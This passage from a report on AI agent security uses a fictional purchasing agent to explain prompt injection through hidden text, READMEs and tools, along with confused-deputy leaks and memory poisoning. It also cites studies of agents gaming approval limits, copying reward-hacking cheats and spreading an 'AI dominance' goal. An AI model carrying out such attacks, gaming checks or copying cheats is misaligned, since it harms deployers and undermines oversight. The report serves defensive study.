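# Security assurance for AI agents: technical controls and governance

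## What an AI agent is and what security assurance means

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Organisations use agents to write code, research questions, answer customers and process documents. An agent can change things outside itself, so a fault or an attack can cause it to make a wrong payment or leak a price. Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated security requirements in stated conditions. This confidence is hard to establish for an agent because its freedom to choose its next step, which makes it useful, also makes its behaviour hard to predict.

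By mid-2026 most companies still gave their agents little freedom. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, drew on talks with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. Many companies ran agents internally, on work that a person or a program could check afterwards, such as code. Where agents dealt with customers, companies confined them to narrow, high-volume tasks under strict limits.

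A purchasing agent fits neither pattern well. For example, a manufacturer might use an agent to read supplier emails, compare quotes, update contracts and request payments. The finance system pays requests under $5,000 immediately and holds larger ones for an employee to approve. The software firm that built the agent is its developer, and the manufacturer that uses it is its deployer. The agent operates inside the company, but it reads what outsiders send, and some of its mistakes cost money before anyone reviews them.

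The company is invented, but security agencies worry about very similar cases. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026 with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance includes a scenario in which an agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems handles procurement approvals and vendor messages.

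### The agent loop and its parts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces one run of an agent asked to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The purchasing agent runs the same way. A control loop waits for an event, in this case a supplier's email with a quote for steel brackets. The software around the model then combines the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, relevant memory (such as last year's price) and the text of the email into an input. The model generates one next step, such as a request to open the attached price list. The software carries out the request, adds the contents of the price list to the input and calls the model again. After several rounds, the agent has found two rival quotes, edited the contract record and submitted a payment request. The model then writes a short report, and the loop waits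 for the next event.

The model does the planning in this cycle. Reid and colleagues use "planning" for outputs that people would associate with planning if a human produced them, and they do not claim that anything like human thought is involved.

The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. Reid and colleagues use the word only for the software that runs this loop, and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". Other writers call all of it scaffolding, and "harness" can also refer to the whole. Approval checkpoints naturally belong in the harness, so the same model can act very independently in one company and have very little independence in another.

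Tools are functions the harness can call for the model, such as searching the mailbox, editing a contract or submitting a payment request. Memory carries information from one step or run to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the text in the model's current context from stores that last for a session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned habits of tool use. If the purchasing agent saves a supplier's bank details in a persistent store, a false entry can remain after the email that caused it is gone.

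Permissions determine which of these functions work and what they can act on. They matter because, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out, a tool call uses delegated authority. When the purchasing agent submits a payment request, the finance system treats it as coming from the company.

A chatbot can contain the same model as an agent, but it produces text and a person decides what to do with it. A buyer may notice a chatbot's misreading of a quote before ordering, whereas the purchasing agent may already have placed the order. NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It asked about systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the system itself, and excluded chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously. The difference also limits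 how well a model's safety training carries over to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* treats that training as necessary but insufficient for agents, because developers train the relevant behaviour on single exchanges rather than long runs of actions.

Agents are harder to distinguish from ordinary automation. The loop separates an agent from a fixed sequence of model calls, but Reid and colleagues concede that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have loops too. The newer agents differ in their generality. A conventional purchasing program might match each invoice to an order number and pay if the amounts agree, and an auditor can read every branch its programmer wrote. The purchasing agent gets a goal such as "renew the bracket contract on the best terms" and the model works out the steps during the run. An auditor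 therefore can't read those steps in advance, and the same instruction may produce different steps on another run.

### Attacks, controls and what remains

Prompt injection is text, placed in content an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. An attacker could target the purchasing agent by hiding white text on the white page of a quote, claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed and telling the agent to update the contract and pay the open invoice today.

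*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both the company's instructions and the supplier's email. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but in the NCSC's view these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

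The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted party that someone without authority can persuade to use its authority for them. The NCSC says that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", which leaves room for defences that make them less likely to succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes that statement but goes further, presenting current mitigations as doomed to failure.

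Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The principle predates AI agents, and NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry already covers "processes acting on behalf of users". The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is clearer about the time limit, advising organisations to restrict access to the exact resources, operations and periods a job requires. For example, the purchasing agent might be allowed to read only the purchasing mailbox, and to edit a contract only while its renewal is open.

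A technical control, such as the $5,000 limit, is a mechanism in software or hardware that prevents, limits, detects or reverses an action. A governance framework is a set of rules that says who may decide, who must check, who is responsible for harm and what must be recorded. In the manufacturer's case, it might make the head of purchasing responsible for every contract the agent changes and require the finance team to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details. One procedure often uses both. For example, a technical control in the finance system holds a $9,000 request, and the governance framework determines who may release it and what that person must check first.

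Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines it similarly. Even with the limit, a deceived purchasing agent can still send $4,900 to a fraudster, more than once.

The official vocabulary for AI agent security is still changing. In November 2026, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

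### Security and safety

Security, in the narrow sense, concerns attackers who deliberately try to make the agent do harm. Safety concerns harm from the agent's own errors or from aims nobody meant it to have. The hidden text in the quote is a security problem. If the model misreads a decimal comma and orders ten times too many brackets, that is a safety problem.

Unwanted aims are a less familiar problem than errors. Suppose the company instructs the agent to get every invoice paid within ten days, and the agent splits a $9,000 invoice in two so that neither half needs approval. This meets the target but defeats the purpose of the approval rule. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

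The US standards, signals-intelligence and civilian cyber-defence agencies have begun to write the distinction into guidance on incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. (The document calls such systems "super intelligence" agents, but its description of them closely follows the one NIST gave for AI agents in January.) An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate with the agent, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. On these definitions, the split invoice could be a control incident, but the payment prompted by hidden text would not fundamentally be one. The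 agencies include unauthorised financial transactions in their examples of what a control incident can involve.

In practice, the two kinds of harm occur through the same tool and under the same permissions, and the two payments look alike in the accounts until someone reads the agent's logs. NIST's January request for information accordingly treats three things as security problems: attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. People would once have classed the third as a reliability problem.

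An attacker can also exploit an agent's ordinary faults without breaking into a system. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and the request looks like routine maintenance.

The distinction still matters when someone weighs evidence. Errors tend to occur at some rate, which a long run of normal work can help estimate fairly well. But an attacker searches for an input that works, then reuses it. A purchasing agent that misreads one quote in ten thousand may be accurate enough for any buyer and still be easy to exploit for a fraudster who has found a sentence that manipulates it.

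### Assurance for a claim, in conditions, for a period

NIST's glossary includes an older definition of assurance as a "measure of confidence" and a newer one, adapted from an international standard, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The newer definition is better because it requires reasons for the confidence. A purchasing manager who has watched the agent work for a month may feel very confident, but that confidence should count only as far as the evidence supports it.

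NIST adds that assurance is typically relative to specific claims. "The purchasing agent is secure" is too vague to prove or disprove, but someone can check "No payment of $5,000 or more leaves without a person's approval", chiefly by examining the finance system. "The agent never changes bank details based on an email alone" is just as clear, but much harder to support if it depends on how the model responds to emails nobody has written yet. An assurance case sets out such a claim with its evidence and assumptions.

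Reid and colleagues distinguish assurance activities, which test whether the controls work, from tests of whether the agent itself is reliable. For example, if the company submits a $6,000 request and the finance system holds it, the result is evidence about the limit, but not about how often the model would try to get round it.

Every claim also depends on conditions, stated or not, such as the model version, the tools, and the languages suppliers write in. It holds only for a limited time, because the developer updates the model, the company connects a new supplier portal, and fraudsters trade techniques. By autumn, the evidence gathered in spring describes a system that no longer exists. The definition in NIST's *System Assurance* entry covers vulnerabilities introduced at any time during a system's life cycle, deliberately or by accident. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof,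 based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports an AI security model relying on continuous monitoring and updating.

An agent can therefore pass its tests without being secure enough for its intended use. If the developer sent the purchasing agent 500 emails with hidden instructions and it obeyed none of them, the result would cover only those emails, that version of the agent and that set of tools. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real working conditions. The manufacturer would also need to know whether its own mail resembles the test emails, and how much the agent could do if it obeyed a hidden instruction.

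The answer also depends on the agent's task. If the agent only drafts a comparison of quotes for a human buyer, an occasional deception may waste an hour's work, and the company could tolerate a fair number of them. If the agent can make payments, the same failure rate might be unacceptable. Reid and colleagues therefore prescribe no fixed set of controls and leave the deployer to weigh likelihood, harm and cost. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until practices and standards mature. A purchasing agent that can pay suppliers and rewrite contracts is hard to justify under that advice.

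Anyone who calls an agent secure enough to run needs grounds for saying so, and technical controls cannot supply all of them. These grounds can come from design, testing and governance. Design limits what the agent can do, regardless of what text reaches the model. Testing is used to find failures before the agent goes live, and supervision to find them once it is running. Governance determines who may rely on the results and, in the manufacturer's case, who must sign off before the agent can access the finance system.

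## How outside content, tools and changing conditions multiply risk

An attack on an AI agent does damage only if several things go wrong in turn. The agent has to obey the attacker, a harmful action has to be within its reach, and that action has to cost something. Over any period:

expected loss = chance of compromise × chance that a harmful action is then available × loss from that action

Suppose the purchasing agent has a 10% chance of obeying a fraudster this month. If it does, there is a 50% chance that its permissions let it redirect a $4,900 payment. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5 × $4,900, or $245. The company then connects a new supplier portal, which doubles the chance that the agent obeys a fraudster to 20%. The company also loosens the agent's permissions, so that it can always redirect a payment, and raises the approval limit, so that it can send $9,800. Because each of the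 three changes doubles one factor, the expected loss rises eightfold, to $1,960.

An average doesn't show how large a single loss could be. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing $2.45 million also has an expected loss of $245, but a small manufacturer could survive the theft of $4,900 much more easily. The formula still helps show what makes agents risky. Outside content raises the chance of compromise, while the agent's authority and its mix of tools determine what an attacker can do next. Changes to the system after someone has approved it can alter all three numbers.

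### Outside content enters the same channel as instructions

The model receives instructions and outside content in the same input, with no firm separation between them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, traces one attack on a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks the assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant picks a project, copies it and opens its README file, which explains how to install it. An attacker has added an instruction to that file for any AI to download and run a program. The harness puts the whole file into the model's input, the model adds the instruction to its plan, and the assistant runs the program.

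The assistant could not have avoided the danger by ignoring instructions in files, because it had to follow the README to install the software. The purchasing agent also has to follow some requests from outsiders and refuse others. For example, a supplier may ask in a genuine quote for a reference number on the payment, and the agent should include it. The requests it should follow and the ones it should refuse often differ only in meaning.

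Attackers can do this without an account or password, just by writing something the agent will read. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

Outside content reaches an agent through its tools as well as through emails and web pages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools can return arbitrary instructions to the model along with their results. Whoever writes a tool's description can also influence the agent, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

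Developers have had more success defending against attacks that a user types directly than against those in content that an agent processes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its tests of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of those in processed content. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between the rates means little. Still, one would expect a higher failure rate for processed content, because a developer can train a model to rank the company's instructions above a user's, but an agent that distrusted everything it read would be useless.

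### A trusted agent lends its access to someone who lacks it

A supplier cannot write to the manufacturer's contract database, but the purchasing agent can. When the agent submits a change, the database checks that the request comes from the agent's account and that this account may edit contracts. The request passes both checks, so the database accepts the change without checking whether the person whose email prompted it may edit contracts. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

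The procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows how ordinary decisions can multiply risk. The organisation grants the agent broad access to make its work smoother, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, so any later failure can spread to them. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation considers low-risk, and can then do everything the agent can.

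The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. No alert goes off. The logs show a trusted agent using its own permissions, so the activity looks legitimate and takes longer to discover.

Late detection can increase the loss. If the manufacturer reconciles its supplier accounts once a month, a fraudster who can redirect one $4,900 payment may have several weeks to redirect more.

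Prompt injection can confuse a deputy, but so can an open request with no hidden text. The agencies mention a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An employee could ask such a bot when the board plans to discuss redundancies. Even a model that resisted every injection might answer, because the question is ordinary and the bot's permissions are too broad.

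### Harmless tools become harmful in combination

Suppose the purchasing agent can look up rival quotes, read suppliers' emails and send replies, all of which it needs to do to negotiate. One supplier hides a line in an email asking the agent to include the lowest competing price in its reply. The agent reads the email, looks up the price and sends it in the reply. It has permission for each step, but together the steps disclose one supplier's confidential quote to a competitor.

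The leak requires private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel. Without the private data, the agent would have nothing valuable to send the supplier. If it read nothing from outsiders, the supplier could not plant the request, though the agent might still leak a price by mistake. If it could not send anything out, the price would stay in an internal draft.

A tool that only fetches web pages can leak data, which is easy to miss because the tool changes nothing. Every fetch sends an address to a server, so an attacker can ask the agent to load an image from an address that contains the rival price, and then read the price in the server's records.

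Combined permissions can also let an agent send money to an unchecked account. An agent that can only update a supplier's bank details can't make payments, and one that can only pay invoices under $5,000 is fairly safe as long as the money goes to accounts the company has checked. An agent with both permissions can change the supplier's bank details and then pay the new account.

Reviewers tend to approve tools one at a time, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 120 different groups of three, twenty form 1,140, and a twenty-first adds another 190. Checking twenty tools separately therefore leaves most of their possible interactions unexamined. These counts don't measure risk, because most of the groups are harmless and the order in which the tools are used also matters.

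A single tool can also offer many actions. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker who gains influence over the agent can exploit. Tool use can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect agents to chain tools in unanticipated sequences, turning minor errors into major ones.

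### Conditions change after approval

In a customer support scenario from the same guidance, an organisation runs an agent that sorts tickets and calls internal tools to look up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing what the component may do, and grants broad access at start-up. The software caches (saves and reuses) the result of that permission check.

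Later an attacker compromises the scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on the saved "allow" decisions, which were genuine when they were made, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. Because the organisation has not separated its systems well, the attacker can then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The result is financial manipulation and unauthorised access to data.

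Caching avoids checking every request, which takes time and may annoy users, but the saved answer doesn't record the conditions under which it was right. The purchasing agent can also acquire stale permissions more slowly, without any caching. For example, it may have received the right to edit contracts for the spring renewals and kept it because nobody withdrew it in June.

Dehghantanha imagines a malicious calculator add-on that waits for certain phrases before using the agent's privileges. A reviewer who tested it only with sums would not see the malicious behavior. An update can also make a harmless add-on malicious, and the reviewer's approval would then apply only to the previous version.

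Memory can let an attack take effect long after it was planted. In Dehghantanha's classification, an injection in a prompt lasts for a session, but a poisoned document can stay in a search index until a later query retrieves it. An attacker can also leave a false entry in the agent's own memory. For example, a supplier's email in March might lead the purchasing agent to save a note that this supplier has prior approval for price rises of up to 15%. An inspection of March's contracts would find nothing wrong. In September, the supplier raises its price, and the agent retrieves the note without the email that would have revealed its origin and accepts the increase.

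Finally, the model itself can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside content. GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same family, resisted 97.13% (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). If the two tests are comparable, a deployer that moved from Astra to Sol, perhaps by changing one setting, would raise its failure rate almost fourteenfold, from 0.21% to 2.87%.

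Such replacements are frequent. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The model can also change within a session. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The replacement may be more or less resistant to injection, and testing only the usual model does not show which.

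### Repeated exposure

An agent that reads all day gives attackers many chances. Let p be the chance that one exposure compromises it and k the number of exposures. The chance of getting through one unharmed is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each document has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure across 200 documents is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At 0.1% per document, it falls to about 18%.

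These figures are easy to misuse because most documents contain no attack. Developers measure how often an attack succeeds when one is present, but p must also include the chance that a document contains an attack. If one supplier document in 100 contains an attack and 1% of attacks work, p is only 0.01%. The chance of a compromise over 200 documents is then about 2%, and the agent would have to read about 20,000 documents for that chance to reach 86%.

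Independence between attack attempts is also a strong assumption, and it failed in tests. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have reached 79% by the eighth try and virtually 100% by the 200th. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark in which an older model showed a similar pattern. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and at least one of 100 attacks succeeded 63% of the time, where independence would predict 99%.

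A likely explanation is that only some scenarios have a weakness. If 79% of the Opus 4.6 scenarios could be broken, each by about 23% of attempts, and the rest could not, the results would almost exactly match those in the card. Repeated attacks would soon break most of the weak scenarios, and further attempts would compromise few others. When the chance of success varies between scenarios but is fixed within each, the formula overstates the risk of at least one compromise.

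It can also understate the risk, because later attempts are more likely to succeed when the attacker has learned from earlier failures or the agent's memory contains a false entry.

The expected number of compromises is k × p whether or not the exposures are independent, provided p is the average chance per exposure. For 200 documents at 1%, that is two. Suppose all 200 contain the same attack and the agent will obey either all of them or none. The chance of any compromise is then 1%, compared with 87% if the exposures were independent, but a compromise would involve all 200 documents. A company that looked only at the chance of an incident would miss how large the incident could be.

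### Measured rates in 2026

Interpreting a published injection rate requires knowing both the number of attempts and the environment in which the agent works. Injections often succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. Its successors improved in the browser. VentureBeat reports that injections against Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

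Anthropic and OpenAI also publish results on attacks that Gray Swan, a security firm, collects through public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include co-authors from both developers, Meta, and US and UK government institutes, describe one of these contests. OpenAI used 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, computer use and other tools, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for the same number of attempts.

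| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
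| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's outside-content attacks | Average per query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's outside-content attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
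| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's outside-content attacks | Average per query | 2.87% | Cross |

Comparisons within one developer's results are safer than comparisons between developers, who may have used different attacks and safeguards. Even for one model, injection success rates can vary widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra's rates of 0.21% and 8.5% are both correct. If the 15 Gray Swan attempts were independent, 8.5% would imply about 0.6% per attempt. The true rate for a first attempt is likely higher, because some scenarios are probably more vulnerable than others.

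### Whether better models will remove the problem

Recent results give strong grounds for optimism about resistance to injection attacks. On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate fell about eighteenfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, and suggests that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browser agents.

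For a company with few attackers, such progress could be decisive. Suppose the purchasing agent reads 200 documents a month and one in 100 is hostile, which makes 24 attacks a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 60% at GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate and about 5% at Astra's. Some manufacturers might reasonably accept a 5% risk, especially if a single compromise could cost at most $4,900.

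But a fraudster can send far more than 24 emails. At 0.21% per attack, 1,000 independent attacks have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 55 attacks would have the same chance, so a fraudster needs more attempts against the better model but can still succeed. If criminals send 100,000 hostile messages across all the companies that use the better model, and the test rate holds, about 210 will work. This estimate doesn't assume that the attacks are independent.

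Real attacks could succeed more or less often than the test attacks did. Many real fraudsters are probably cruder than OpenAI's automated attacker, but some will be more patient, and they can choose their targets. Measured rates also depend on how hard the tester tries. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its browser attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The later figure for Opus 4.8 was 31.5%, more likely because the test was harder than because the model was less secure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

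Companies may also offset part of the improvement by taking more risks. A manufacturer that trusts a better model might let it read ten times as many documents, or stop checking its smaller payments. If the model read ten times as many hostile documents, that would cancel more than half of an eighteenfold gain, even without counting any increase in the damage each compromise could do.

OpenAI, like the NCSC, expects prompt injection to persist, and says that, like scams and social engineering, it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Fraudsters sometimes deceive employees, and companies cope partly by limiting what one deceived employee can do. A permanent weakness in the model therefore need not rule out using an agent, but it makes the other two factors in the expected loss important.

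Better models help less with those factors. Even if a model resists hidden text, the customer-support agent keeps its stale permission and the contract database still cannot identify who prompted a change. A more capable model may notice some of these problems and stop, but it can also make harmful choices of its own. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each task could be completed safely, but OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer such errors.

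## How failures spread between agents

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that can affect what the others do or know. Suppose the manufacturer splits the purchasing agent's job among three agents. A quote agent reads suppliers' emails and records their offers, a contract agent updates the contracts, and a payment agent submits payment requests. Each agent still runs the same loop, but part of what it reads now comes from another agent.

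One agent's output can become another's input through a message, a form with fixed fields or a shared file. In each case, the receiving agent's harness puts the text into the model's input, next to the company's instructions. Companies can also link agents without meaning to. Reid and colleagues point out that agents working for different employees may meet through a shared document, calendar or codebase. A manufacturer's supplier may also answer emails with its own agent, which the manufacturer cannot inspect or switch off.

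The number of possible links between agents grows faster than the number of agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n agents, so a company that goes from 10 agents to 100 goes from 45 possible pairs to 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Many of those pairs will never exchange anything, so the count is an upper limit on direct links and doesn't measure danger.

Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that businesses rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding tools where one agent hands parts of a job to others. Most of the evidence on how failures spread between agents therefore comes from experiments.

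### False statements accepted as fact

Suppose a supplier's quote requires payment within 30 days, but the quote agent records 60. The contract agent copies the figure into the contract. The payment agent schedules the payment for day 55, and the company owes a late fee. The contract and payment agents worked correctly with the information they had. A form with fixed fields would not have caught the mistake, because 60 is as valid an entry as 30.

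Later agents often fail to repair errors made by earlier ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A false statement becomes harder to remove once agents store it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Another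 agent tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent lost more than eight hours of work.

### Malicious instructions passed on

In the manufacturer's new system, only the quote agent reads emails from outside, so a fraudster can't write to the payment agent directly. But hidden text in a quote may trick the quote agent into passing on a fraudulent request in its own words. The payment agent then receives an instruction from another agent in the system, with no sign that it came from outside. Reid and colleagues note that receiving agents tend to treat such requests as approved.

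In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an idea could keep spreading between agents in this way. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a goal and instructions to spread it. That agent could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the goal. Some goals were harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as AI dominance over people.

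Harmless goals spread more easily than harmful ones. A goal of AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Goals also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them to the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions prevented almost all spread.

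Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", which fits these results. They also warn that larger and more capable systems may strain the protections. For the manufacturer, a single message might be enough to cause harm. An instruction to redirect a payment needs to travel only from the quote agent to the payment agent, and it doesn't have to change either agent's behavior permanently.

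### Bad practices copied

Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other without being told to. For example, the payment agent might get around the approval limit by splitting an invoice, and the finance system might pay both halves. If a shared log marks both payments as accepted, other agents that read the log could do the same.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report a task they could not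 complete. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams of 4 or 16 in the first round. Each team had a shared record that marked a teammate's code as accepted if it passed the tests, but the record was still empty in that round. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

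Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

This has two plausible explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when they had no example to copy. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat marked as rejected. Timing mattered too. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

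Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and submissions were unlabelled. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

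Most of the first 11% must have had a reason to cheat other than the planted cheater's example, because only six of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, about 3%, could see its code. A follow-up experiment suggests that one reason was seeing teammates fail. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% of agents cheated, whereas none did in a team of the same size with an empty record. One bad example also does not always spread, since none of the 3,055 agents working on the other problem cheated.

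The experiments are strong evidence that some agents copy cheats they see accepted, but they don't show how often this happens in companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The choice of model matters, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in an earlier study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

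Failures also appear to spread between agents in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checker accept a false proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

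The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board, but cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly the misbehavior spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

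### Tasks that go round in circles

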